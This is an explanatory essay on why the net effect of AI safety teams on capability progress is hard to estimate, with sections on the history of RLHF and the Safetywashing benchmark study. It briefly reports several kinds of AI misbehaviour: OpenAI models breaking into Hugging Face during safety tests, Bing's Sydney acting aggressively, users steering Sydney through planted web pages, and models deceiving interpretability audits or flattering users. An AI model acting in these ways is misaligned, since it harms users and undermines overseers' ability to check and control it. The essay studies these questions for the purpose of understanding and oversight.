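# Why the net effect of safety teams on AI progress is so hard to estimate

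## What does it mean to ask whether safety teams speed up or slow down AI?

A safety team is a group at an AI company whose stated job is to find, prevent or reduce dangerous behaviour in the company's models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have such teams. These companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable models, and they put far more people and money into making models more capable than into making them safe. People who worry about advanced AI have argued for years about how safety teams affect capability progress, the rate at which AI systems become able to do harder or longer tasks. Some critics say the teams speed it up. Defenders say that any speed-up is tiny or worthwhile, and some think the teams slow progress down. Nobody has established even the direction of the effect, and the people arguing about it are often asking different questions.

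### What the teams do

Alignment training shapes a model to behave as its developers intend. One task is to write the document that sets out how the model should behave. Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design Anthropic's document for its model Claude. Carlsmith's essay explaining the move is also one of the more candid defences of doing safety work inside a lab.

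Interpretability research tries to work out what goes on inside a model. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah, an interpretability researcher, has described its most direct use as an audit. Before releasing a model, the developers use every interpretability tool they have to check what it learned. If it learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they discard it and train another. This check works only if the model is not trying to deceive the tools.

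Testers look for dangerous abilities, for example by giving a model a hacking exercise in a closed environment and seeing how far it gets. Tests can go wrong, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported the breach, and also reported that fast development and rising computing costs are putting pressure on testers.

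Safeguards are the protections around a model in use. In chain-of-thought monitoring, for instance, a person or a second program reads the notes a model writes while working out an answer and flags signs of trouble. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that one advocacy institute gave the labs credit for this monitoring and for interpretability research, but judged the measures inadequate to keep a sufficiently capable system under human control.

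### The charge against the teams, and two replies

Halt advocates want an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI. PauseAI US, founded by Holly Elmore, campaigns for an international treaty that would pause frontier development until it has representative oversight and can proceed safely, according to her Future of Life Institute profile. Marchers in San Francisco called for a stop to the "AI race" in July 2026, and Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, heard from researchers who think safety is falling behind. The American government has shown little interest in a halt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the country cannot pause because China will not (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

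Advocates of halting AI development make a technical complaint and a political one against safety teams. The technical complaint is that anyone who understands a model well enough to control it also understands it well enough to improve it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades, made a careful version of this argument in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supports interpretability research, but he expects that if the field gets far enough to matter, it will "start stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us", and he asked researchers to keep such findings private.

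The political complaint is that a respected safety team makes a lab look responsible, so the lab can go on building larger models without having solved the central problem of how to control a system more capable than its makers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think poorly of the labs' progress on that problem. The chapter about it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science", according to the online companion *Resources for Chapter 11*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* explains the disagreement with an analogy. People inside the labs may see building AI and aligning it as complementary, like building airplanes and keeping them from crashing. The analogy fails if one bad crash could end the world and nobody yet knows how to prevent it, because then the best hope is to delay the first flight.

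Defenders often reply that the speed-up is tiny. They usually argue that because safety researchers are a small fraction of the people who improve AI but a large fraction of the people who make it safe, their work should matter much more for safety than for speed. Soares himself guessed in 2023 that interpretability was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and one reader who answered him had seen only two papers in which interpretability results improved language models. Both are three-year-old impressions from people who had not searched systematically. The headcount argument also assumes that a safety researcher's ideas improve capabilities about as much as anyone else's, which may not hold if a single safety result turns out to be unusually useful.

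The other reply is that safety work does speed up AI but is worth it. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised 2024), an 80,000 Hours career guide based partly on surveys of experts, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a learned prediction of which answers people prefer. RLHF helps developers control models and has arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance, though it says that which research does so is very controversial. Carlsmith starts from premises that a halt advocate would accept. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, thinks no company has an adequate plan, and supports a coordinated halt in principle. But he argues that most versions of a halt provide time, and that somebody has to use it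 to learn how to make these systems safe.

He is not unusual in this. Bagiński and Buteau, in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, say that many people who join the labs to work on safety would prefer a ban on building AI of human-level generality to the current path. So the two camps largely agree about the danger, but they disagree about what happens when someone who sees it goes to work at a lab.

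### The net effect, in days

The dispute about speed needs a quantity. Pick a capability, say the ability to complete software projects that take a skilled engineer a week. Let D(with) be the date on which it arrives in the actual world, where safety teams exist, and D(without) the date on which it would have arrived had they not. The net effect is

N = D(without) − D(with), in days.

If the capability arrives on 19 February but would have arrived on 1 March without safety teams, N is +10 and the teams sped AI up. If it would have arrived on 9 February without them, N is −10 and they slowed it down.

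The answer also depends on what "arrives" means, because a lab can have a capability long before its customers do. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A safety team that holds back a release delays the public's access to a capability but may not change when the lab gets it. This gap matters more as labs use their own models to build the next ones, because an unreleased model can then speed up research.

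Another limitation of N is that it captures only changes in speed. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* counts three things as slowing dangerous AI: reducing the speed of progress in general, shifting effort from riskier work to other work, and halting some categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. A safety team that persuaded its company to replace a risky training method with a safer one, without changing the arrival date, would have an N of zero.

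Safety teams can speed up AI progress by producing ideas that others can reuse. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) observes that models people do not understand are harder to use, harder to improve and riskier to rely on. A tool that shows how a model works will tend to help with all three. Safety teams can also speed up progress by making products more useful. 80,000 Hours describes how a model that does what people want gets more users, good products attract investment, and investment can pay for more fundamental progress.

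The last way safety teams can speed up AI progress is by improving a company's reputation, which helps it recruit. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model), moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He resigned within the year, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. That reputation helped Anthropic gain a capability researcher, but it is less clear that the industry as a whole gained anything, since he had been doing the same work at OpenAI.

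Two channels lower N. Safety teams can cause a company to withhold or postpone a release, though not every delay is due to them. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration held up several models in the summer of 2026. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Attributing all of the year's delays to safety teams would therefore overstate their effect.

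Safety work also takes staff and computing power that could have gone into capability research, but the amounts are easy to overstate. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which was to work on controlling systems more capable than people. It disbanded the team in 2024, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites reporting that it never kept the promise. A safety researcher counts as diverted only if she would otherwise have done capability work, and someone who would prefer a ban on such work might well have stayed out of the industry.

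### What goes missing in the world without the teams

D(without) describes an imaginary world, and its date depends on what one takes out of the real one.

Without a given researcher, a company would usually hire someone else. Replaceability is the question of how much of the researcher's work would then get done anyway, and how soon. Some people argue that replaceability makes any one person's effect negligible, but 80,000 Hours disagrees in a guide. A job offer is some evidence that the person will do the work better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce. The guide also says that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight, which is a reason for caution about any estimate of one person's net effect.

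If we instead imagine removing a single result, such as RLHF, the company keeps its staff, and the effect on AI progress depends on how long another group would have taken to find the same thing.

The effect of one company's whole safety team depends on what the company would otherwise do with the money and the people. A reader asked Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, whether it would be better if nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind worked on safety, if the companies spent less on it, or if they filled the same posts with less capable or less worried people. N could easily have a different sign in each of these three cases. Ellen first answered that it depends on what one means by working on safety. The end of the Superalignment team doesn't show what would have happened without it, because disbanding a team does not remove its members from the industry.

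The largest removal is the whole field of AI safety since about 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. The field includes academics, nonprofit researchers, company staff, and perhaps some of the labs themselves. Concern about dangerous AI was part of OpenAI's stated purpose, and the former OpenAI researchers who started Anthropic in 2021 said they would put safety first. If neither company would exist without the field, N for the field could be years. Someone can therefore consistently believe that one more safety researcher today barely changes the arrival date and that the field as a whole made it much earlier.

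The effects of removing researchers one at a time also don't add up to the effect of removing them all at once. Suppose two researchers are about to discover the same useful trick, which nobody else would find for another 100 days. Removing either one changes nothing, so each has an N of zero, but removing both delays the trick by 100 days. If a discovery instead needs two people working together, removing either one delays it by the full amount, so adding their separate effects counts the delay twice.

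### Pace and risk

Judging whether safety teams are a good thing takes more than a precise value of N. Let c be the amount by which each day of earlier arrival raises the chance of catastrophe, and b the amount by which the teams' work directly lowers it. The change in risk is roughly cN − b. With invented numbers, if the teams bring a capability forward by 30 days and each day adds 0.01 percentage points of risk, the speed-up adds 0.3 points, and the work is worth doing if it directly removes more than that. Defenders who say the speed-up is tiny are making a claim about N. They could also accept a fairly large N and argue that the work removes more risk than the speed-up adds, which is a claim about b and c.

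People disagree about c at least as much as about N. Halt advocates think c is large, since each day lost leaves less time to find a solution or agree a treaty. 80,000 Hours gives a reason why it might be small or even negative. If computing power keeps growing while AI research stands still, the later advance could come faster and leave less time to adapt (an overhang). Another reason is that researchers may need strong models to learn how to align them, so slower AI also means slower alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present that argument as part of the case for racing to build advanced AI, a case they reject.

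One reader of Soares's post said he would rather have capabilities arrive six months sooner, with good interpretability tools that anyone can use to look inside their models, than have six more months and no such tools. In the terms above, he accepts an N of about 180 days because he thinks b is larger than that. He also said he could be wrong about how interpretability progresses, and his choice depends on the tools coming into wide use.

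A slower industry can also be a more dangerous one. If only the more cautious labs act on what safety researchers find, they fall behind and less cautious labs take the lead, so N for the industry might be slightly negative while the risk goes up. 80,000 Hours makes the converse point that an unusually responsible company could reduce the danger from reckless rivals by moving faster, provided such a company exists. Carlsmith counts acceleration among the harms Anthropic does and still thinks the company does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He adds that his decision to work there does not depend on this view, because one person's work can reduce risk inside a company that increases it.

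### The obstacles to an estimate

Only D(with) can be observed, so any estimate of N depends on a judgement about D(without). The most disputed judgement is whether chatbots would have arrived as soon without safety researchers' work on RLHF. It is also unclear which research counts as safety research, since the same paper can advance both safety and capabilities. Ideas pass from safety research into capability research without being fully documented, and researchers move between the two and take their skills with them. Outsiders seldom learn how long a safety team delayed a training run or a release, and faster progress afterwards may make up part of the delay. The few published estimates in days are based on different assumptions about these points. Measurements of AI progress might in principle help decide between them, if an effect of this size can be detected in the data.

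## Would chatbots have arrived as soon without safety researchers' work on human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the natural test case for claims about how safety researchers affected AI progress. Its developers were worried about dangerous AI and gave safety as their reason for the work. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which drew enormous attention and money into AI after its release in November 2022. If safety research ever sped up AI progress noticeably, it probably did so here. The people involved also argued about this in public within a few months of the release, so readers can examine their reasoning.

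### How the method works

A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, which does not teach it to do what a user asks. When researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to write a story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with more writing assignments. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, began to tell the story. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made it.

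Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate about 13,000 of them. This step, supervised fine-tuning, is ordinary machine learning. Much of the later dispute is about whether a company could have stopped after it.

Next, the model produced several answers to the same prompt and a contractor ranked them. A separate model, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r that predicts the contractor's choice:

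P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in the same way. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Ranking collects those choices efficiently, because ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

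In the last step the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers that score well. No person has to read these answers. Without a restraint, however, the language model can drift towards strange text that the reward model has never seen and scores wrongly. The training therefore subtracts a penalty:

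R = r − β log(π_new / π_old)

Here π_new is the probability the language model now gives to an answer, π_old is the probability it gave before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become far more likely needs a much higher score to offset the penalty.

Training the largest InstructGPT model with human feedback took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

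### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who led much of this work at OpenAI, explained his reasons for doing it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Since 2015 he had thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a capable system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He wanted to work on fixes for those problems, but most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they had no interest in how it might fail later. He worked on RLHF partly to get past that objection.

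Paul Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him to use real people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The safety reason for using human feedback was that people find it hard to write down a goal such as "clean the table" without leaving something out, and an agent may then satisfy the written goal without doing what they wanted. OpenAI warned in *Learning from human preferences* (2017) that getting a complex goal slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour.

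Christiano wanted to move on to language models quickly, but a prototype he and Alec Radford built in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who hoped to go beyond RLHF by having AI systems debate one another in front of a human judge, started a larger team in 2018. Its first result was Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). With 5,000 human comparisons they taught a version of GPT-2 to continue a passage in a chosen style, and people preferred its continuations to those of the untuned model 86% of the time. Summarising went less well. After 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some contractors checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The team worked on language because people express complicated values in it, so they expected learning from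 judgements about text to be a key to making reinforcement learning safe for real tasks.

Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used larger models and oversaw the contractors more closely. People preferred the summaries of a small model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They wrote that part of their motive was that invented facts in a summary are easy to spot, while the mistakes of more powerful systems would be subtler and more dangerous.

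Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021. Ryan Lowe led the alignment team's effort to put RLHF into products, which produced InstructGPT. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues still gave safety reasons for the work. They described RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning systems smarter than people, and they wanted to test alignment methods on real customers because earlier alignment research had been rather abstract.

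A safety motive is harder to find in the last step, from InstructGPT to ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same methods with slightly different data. It made ChatGPT free during a trial period to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses.

### Would someone else have built it?

In a post about two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano claimed that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since imitating good demonstrations worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the post appeared, replied that he was very confused by this, because he saw RLHF as approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and the most successful AI product ever released.

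Habryka also argued that nobody else had been about to do the same thing. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, though it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. He said that in that time no other capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF pipeline, and he discounted Anthropic because much of its staff had come from OpenAI. He thought supervised training was a poor substitute because good demonstrations are painful to produce and give a company less control over details such as whether the model makes controversial statements. He considered such statements the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

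Christiano said RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman was a reinforcement learning researcher who had turned to language models after the success of GPT-3, and Christiano expected he would have produced RLHF or something equally good on his own. Habryka was not convinced. He said Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

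The published record doesn't show what Schulman would have done. He and colleagues devised the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF uses in its last step, and they designed it for general use, which fits Christiano's description of him. But he also co-authored the 2022 InstructGPT paper, so he had worked on the project he would supposedly have replaced.

The record gives more evidence on whether the ideas were available to others. Christiano and colleagues listed a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings and rankings, and said that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. The formula that turns scores into preferences dates from 1952. Ziegler and colleagues' penalty on drifting too far from the original model came from work by Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue. Ziegler and colleagues also reported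 that Böhm and colleagues had, at the same time, learned a reward for summaries from human ratings and trained a model on it. Others were therefore likely to combine these parts, as Böhm and colleagues did.

Earlier work on human feedback is weaker evidence than it seems that chatbots would have arrived as soon without safety researchers. Christiano and colleagues claimed scale as their own contribution, and a method that works on a small research problem can take years to become a product. The first OpenAI project on language models needed substantial new infrastructure and took about two and a half times as long as Christiano had planned. A capability team that started in 2021 or 2022 would have had better models and tools and might have finished much faster, but nobody knows how much.

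DeepMind is the obvious candidate for a lab that could have developed RLHF independently. But its safety team did the work, so it isn't the independent example that Habryka wanted. DeepMind (2017) also described the Atari and robot experiments as part of an ongoing collaboration with OpenAI, and Irving later moved to DeepMind. The low cost of RLHF is ambiguous evidence too. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained with RLHF to a plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. Such a large, cheap gain gave every company a reason to look for it, but that also makes it a little surprising that more of them had not.

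Habryka raised another objection, though he cautioned that he might be misremembering. People who worked on RLHF had told him that it was unlikely to matter much commercially, because otherwise capability researchers would already be doing it. The same people had defended their work by saying that it might not happen without them. If so, he thought, they could not now say that its commercial effects would have happened anyway. Christiano replied that he had always expected RLHF to happen, and that the value was in having it earlier so that safety researchers could start on the next problem.

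This reply is consistent, but if the safety benefit came from having RLHF early, any commercial effect of having it early should be counted too. The two effects need not be equal, since an early method can help researchers immediately but matter to customers only once the models are good enough to sell. Christiano conceded that the safety benefit had been smaller than he hoped. Most of the follow-up work did not function well on models of GPT-3's size, and he had underestimated the size that methods like debate would need by about a factor of 100. Safety researchers could have waited and worked on something else in the meantime.

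### What the comparisons between models show

Chatbots didn't need RLHF, even if no one but safety researchers would have developed it quickly. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher then at Open Philanthropy, thought ChatGPT caused a sensation because it was free and came in a convenient chat window. She guessed that a chatbot built with imitation and clever prompting would have impressed journalists and investors about as much. Christiano agreed that the interface and easy access mattered more than the training method.

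To separate the training method from the interface, one would want a model for each combination of the two.

| | Interface for developers | Free chat window for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | text-davinci-002 | No clean example |
| RLHF | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |

The dispute is about how a well-made supervised chatbot would have done if anyone could have used it for free. That combination is missing from the evidence, so each side tried to infer the answer from other models.

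Ouyang and colleagues ran the most careful experiment, because they started every version from GPT-3. Contractors preferred the largest RLHF model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, to GPT-3 with well-chosen examples in its prompt in 71%, and to GPT-3 trained only on demonstrations in about 73%. This is strong evidence that RLHF improved answers to the kinds of request OpenAI's customers sent, but weaker evidence about what would have happened without RLHF. The RLHF model was trained on the demonstrations plus people's rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. A company that didn't know about RLHF could have spent the money for those rankings on more and better demonstrations, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap that would have closed.

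The same experiment compared InstructGPT with models trained on FLAN and T0, public collections of language tasks that other researchers had rewritten as instructions to train models to follow them. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to models trained on either collection in nearly 80% of comparisons. But the FLAN and T0 models also did slightly worse than the one OpenAI trained only on demonstrations, so part of InstructGPT's advantage came from OpenAI's data. The public collections leaned towards questions with answers that a computer can check. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming, which any company with many customers could have learned.

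Christiano relied on a comparison between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, trained by supervised learning, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. He called the difference modest. A developer who used the models most days said the big improvement had come earlier, with the move from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002. Another reader had run small Turing tests with text-davinci-002 and found the results unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was qualitatively better at conversation on the day it came out.

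RLHF may not be the only difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Readers pointed out that OpenAI might have used newer training data for the later model or added other improvements. OpenAI also built text-davinci-002 on a newer, stronger underlying model than GPT-3, so its gains over GPT-3 cannot show how much supervised training achieves by itself. More fundamentally, text-davinci-002 had already learned from human feedback, because OpenAI had people rate the model's own answers and then trained it to imitate the ones they rated highest. The small gap between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 therefore shows at most that the reinforcement learning step added little, not that a company that had never collected people's ratings of its model's answers would have done as well.

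One reader suggested Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, as a possible example of an impressive chatbot made without RLHF. It seemed to rely on prompting and on training with role-play dialogue. But the same reader said its models might have had RLHF too, and nobody in the discussion knew. Even if they hadn't, a role-play service can tolerate odd answers that would ruin a general assistant.

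In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious for its aggressive behaviour towards users. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed, from outside the company, that Microsoft had trained it for a few months without RLHF. Habryka saw Sydney as a real test of the next best alternative to RLHF and called the result "economically unviable". Another commenter replied that Microsoft had just trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, both made without RLHF, did not. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, it would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT.

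Sydney is weak evidence for either side. Its relevance depends on a guess about how Microsoft, a different company with different data, trained it. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted pages for it to find to steer its behaviour, which they could not do to ChatGPT. Still, the episode drew attention to a model's worst answers, which the comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 had missed. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. The worst answers matter a great deal to a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot, but hardly at all to a user who generates five answers and keeps the best one. So the value of RLHF may depend on who is using the model and for what.

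The claim about the interface is also hard to test. Text-davinci-003 had RLHF but no free chat window, and it caused no comparable stir. But OpenAI had released it only a few days before ChatGPT, so there was little time for it to cause one. ChatGPT also seemed to keep track of longer conversations than earlier models. One user thought this was a major change, and another attributed it to something other than RLHF. A free chat window was probably necessary for such a large sensation, but without an example of a good supervised model released with one, we can't tell whether it would have been sufficient.

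### Later substitutes for RLHF

Since 2023 researchers have found ways to do without parts of RLHF. According to *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, Rafailov and colleagues in 2023 proposed direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on people's comparisons with no separate reward model. If such substitutes were easy to find, Christiano's view that people would have managed somehow becomes more plausible.

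The idea follows from the two formulas above. For any set of scores, one can work out which language model best balances a high score against a low penalty. For that model, the score of an answer equals β log(π_new / π_old) plus a number that depends only on the prompt. The formula for preferences uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so that number cancels. The formula then predicts which answer people prefer using only the language model's own probabilities. Developers can adjust the language model directly until the predictions fit the comparisons, and skip the reinforcement learning.

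Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed another method in 2024. It needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable, rather than comparisons between answers.

Other researchers have replaced the human judges. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), a language model reads a conversation and two possible replies, and chooses the reply that better fits a given principle, regardless of how good the replies are otherwise. Christiano said in the 2023 discussion that he and his colleagues had foreseen something like this. They had thought models might eventually predict human judgements well enough that nobody would need to collect new ones.

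Direct preference optimisation and AI feedback show that neither a reward model nor a human judge is essential today, but they are much weaker evidence about 2022. Direct preference optimisation starts from the same goal as RLHF, a high score with a penalty for drifting from the original model, which OpenAI's researchers had applied to language models in 2019. Without their work, somebody might have found the simpler method first, or might not have looked for it until much later. AI feedback needs a model that follows instructions well enough to act as a judge, and in 2022 the best models of that kind had learned from people's ratings. So substitutes that are easy to use now may have depended on the earlier work on human feedback.

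### Why the two sides do not converge

Habryka said he would have changed his mind if he had seen RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano and his colleagues had not directly influenced. That evidence is no longer available. OpenAI's researchers published the main steps as they went, so other labs had little reason to invent the method separately, and every lab that adopted it after November 2022 had seen what ChatGPT did.

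The two men still differ on how technology develops. Christiano said that he tends to think fundamentals matter more, while Habryka tends to see events as more contingent and random. The fundamentals here were that models were improving quickly and the public had not noticed. Christiano thought the public was bound to notice, and that without ChatGPT it would probably have done so when GPT-4 was released. Habryka thought that a few products have outsized effects, so one company's decision to release one chatbot could change how much money went into AI and which companies joined the race. Their estimates of the delay were closer than their arguments suggest, at a few weeks for Christiano and a few months for Habryka.

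Neither Habryka nor Christiano could show what would have happened if nobody at OpenAI had worked on RLHF for safety reasons, so each relied on his general view. As a result, they interpret the same fact differently. Apart from Anthropic, Habryka knew of no capability-focused lab that had built an RLHF pipeline by the time ChatGPT came out. He takes this to mean that chatbots would have had to wait for one, while Christiano takes it to mean that nobody had needed one yet.

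## Which research counts as safety work and which as capability work?

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how much RLHF mattered, but both treated it as something safety researchers had contributed. Other people argue about whether RLHF is a safety method at all, and any estimate of safety research's net effect depends on the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one method brought a capability forward by 30 days while everything else safety researchers did delayed it by 5. Safety research then sped AI up by 25 days if the method counts as safety work, but slowed it down by 5 days if the method counts as capability work that safety researchers happened to do.

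### Capability as a side effect

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed sorting research by its effects. A researcher who wants a model to score better on a safety test might produce one that improves only on that test, or one that also reasons and predicts better in general. The general improvement in the second model is a capability externality, a side effect of research done for safety.

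Hendrycks and Mazeika use truthfulness as one example. A model can become more truthful by being right more often, by judging better how confident to be (calibration), or by being more honest about what it believes. Capability researchers already work on making models right more often, so they advised safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's other example is training models on user preferences, including with RLHF. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy them on summaries, questions and code tends to make it more capable. Search engines and advertising systems had long used people's choices in the same way. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested modelling more lasting values instead, such as friendship and knowledge.

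Capability teams can also improve safety scores without trying to. For example, pretraining makes models more accurate, more robust, and easier to monitor.

Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to report a method's effect on both a safety score and a standard test of general ability. They showed that this can work with anomaly detection, or noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Ordinary image classifiers get better at anomaly detection as they get more accurate, but some methods improve it with little change in accuracy.

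### The Safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, measured how closely scores on common safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) correlate with general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They took 26 chat models and 27 base models (models that have had only pretraining) and collected their scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. Then they found the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its weighted total:

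capability score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂

Here b₁ to b₁₂ are the model's rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, one of the strongest chat models in the set, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56. This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation between chat models and 78.3% of the variation between base models.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relation, and −100% the reverse order. Because they arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score is safer, a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

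| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that another model rates highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against an anonymous rival | 62.1% |
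| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated text that defeats safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

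For comparison, they noted that mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American admissions tests, correlate at 81.5%, and that the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They called anything under 40% low. A benchmark usually correlates more strongly with a combined score than with another single benchmark, so 67.5% is an easy figure to match. That makes the 62.1% for Chatbot Arena less striking than it looks, but the figures above 75% are still hard to dismiss.

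Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated closely with capability. A benchmark's label was a poor guide to whether it did. ANLI and GCG both test whether a language model withstands inputs designed to fool it, but ANLI's correlation with capability was 81.5% and GCG's was −28.4%. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure the correlation instead of arguing about definitions. They also criticized "safety by association", in which people count a paper as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. Estimates of safety teams' total effect have the same problem, since a team's output includes whatever its members chose to work on.

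### Why a correlation across models does not show what safety research does

The 81.2% correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability mostly shows that capability raises the safety score. The study compared finished models of very different sizes, and larger models know more, which helps them with both mathematics and common misconceptions. The study doesn't show that work aimed at the safety score raises capability, which is the claim that the charge against safety teams depends on.

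In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) found patterns inside an existing language model that correspond to honesty. Strengthening these patterns raised the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points, but the researchers did not think it broadly improved the model's general capabilities. If they were right, the score rose by a large amount without much gain in capability, even though TruthfulQA scores correlate with capability across models.

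Ren and colleagues made a similar point with two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is right a fraction P of the time when it states confidence c, a common measure called the Brier score splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (P − c)² + average of P(1 − P)

The Brier score is the sum of two parts, and lower is better. The first part is calibration error, and the second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that does the same at 95%, but the first scores 0.24 and the second about 0.05. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. When a researcher compares two calibration methods on the same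 model, accuracy hardly changes, so the Brier score works well.

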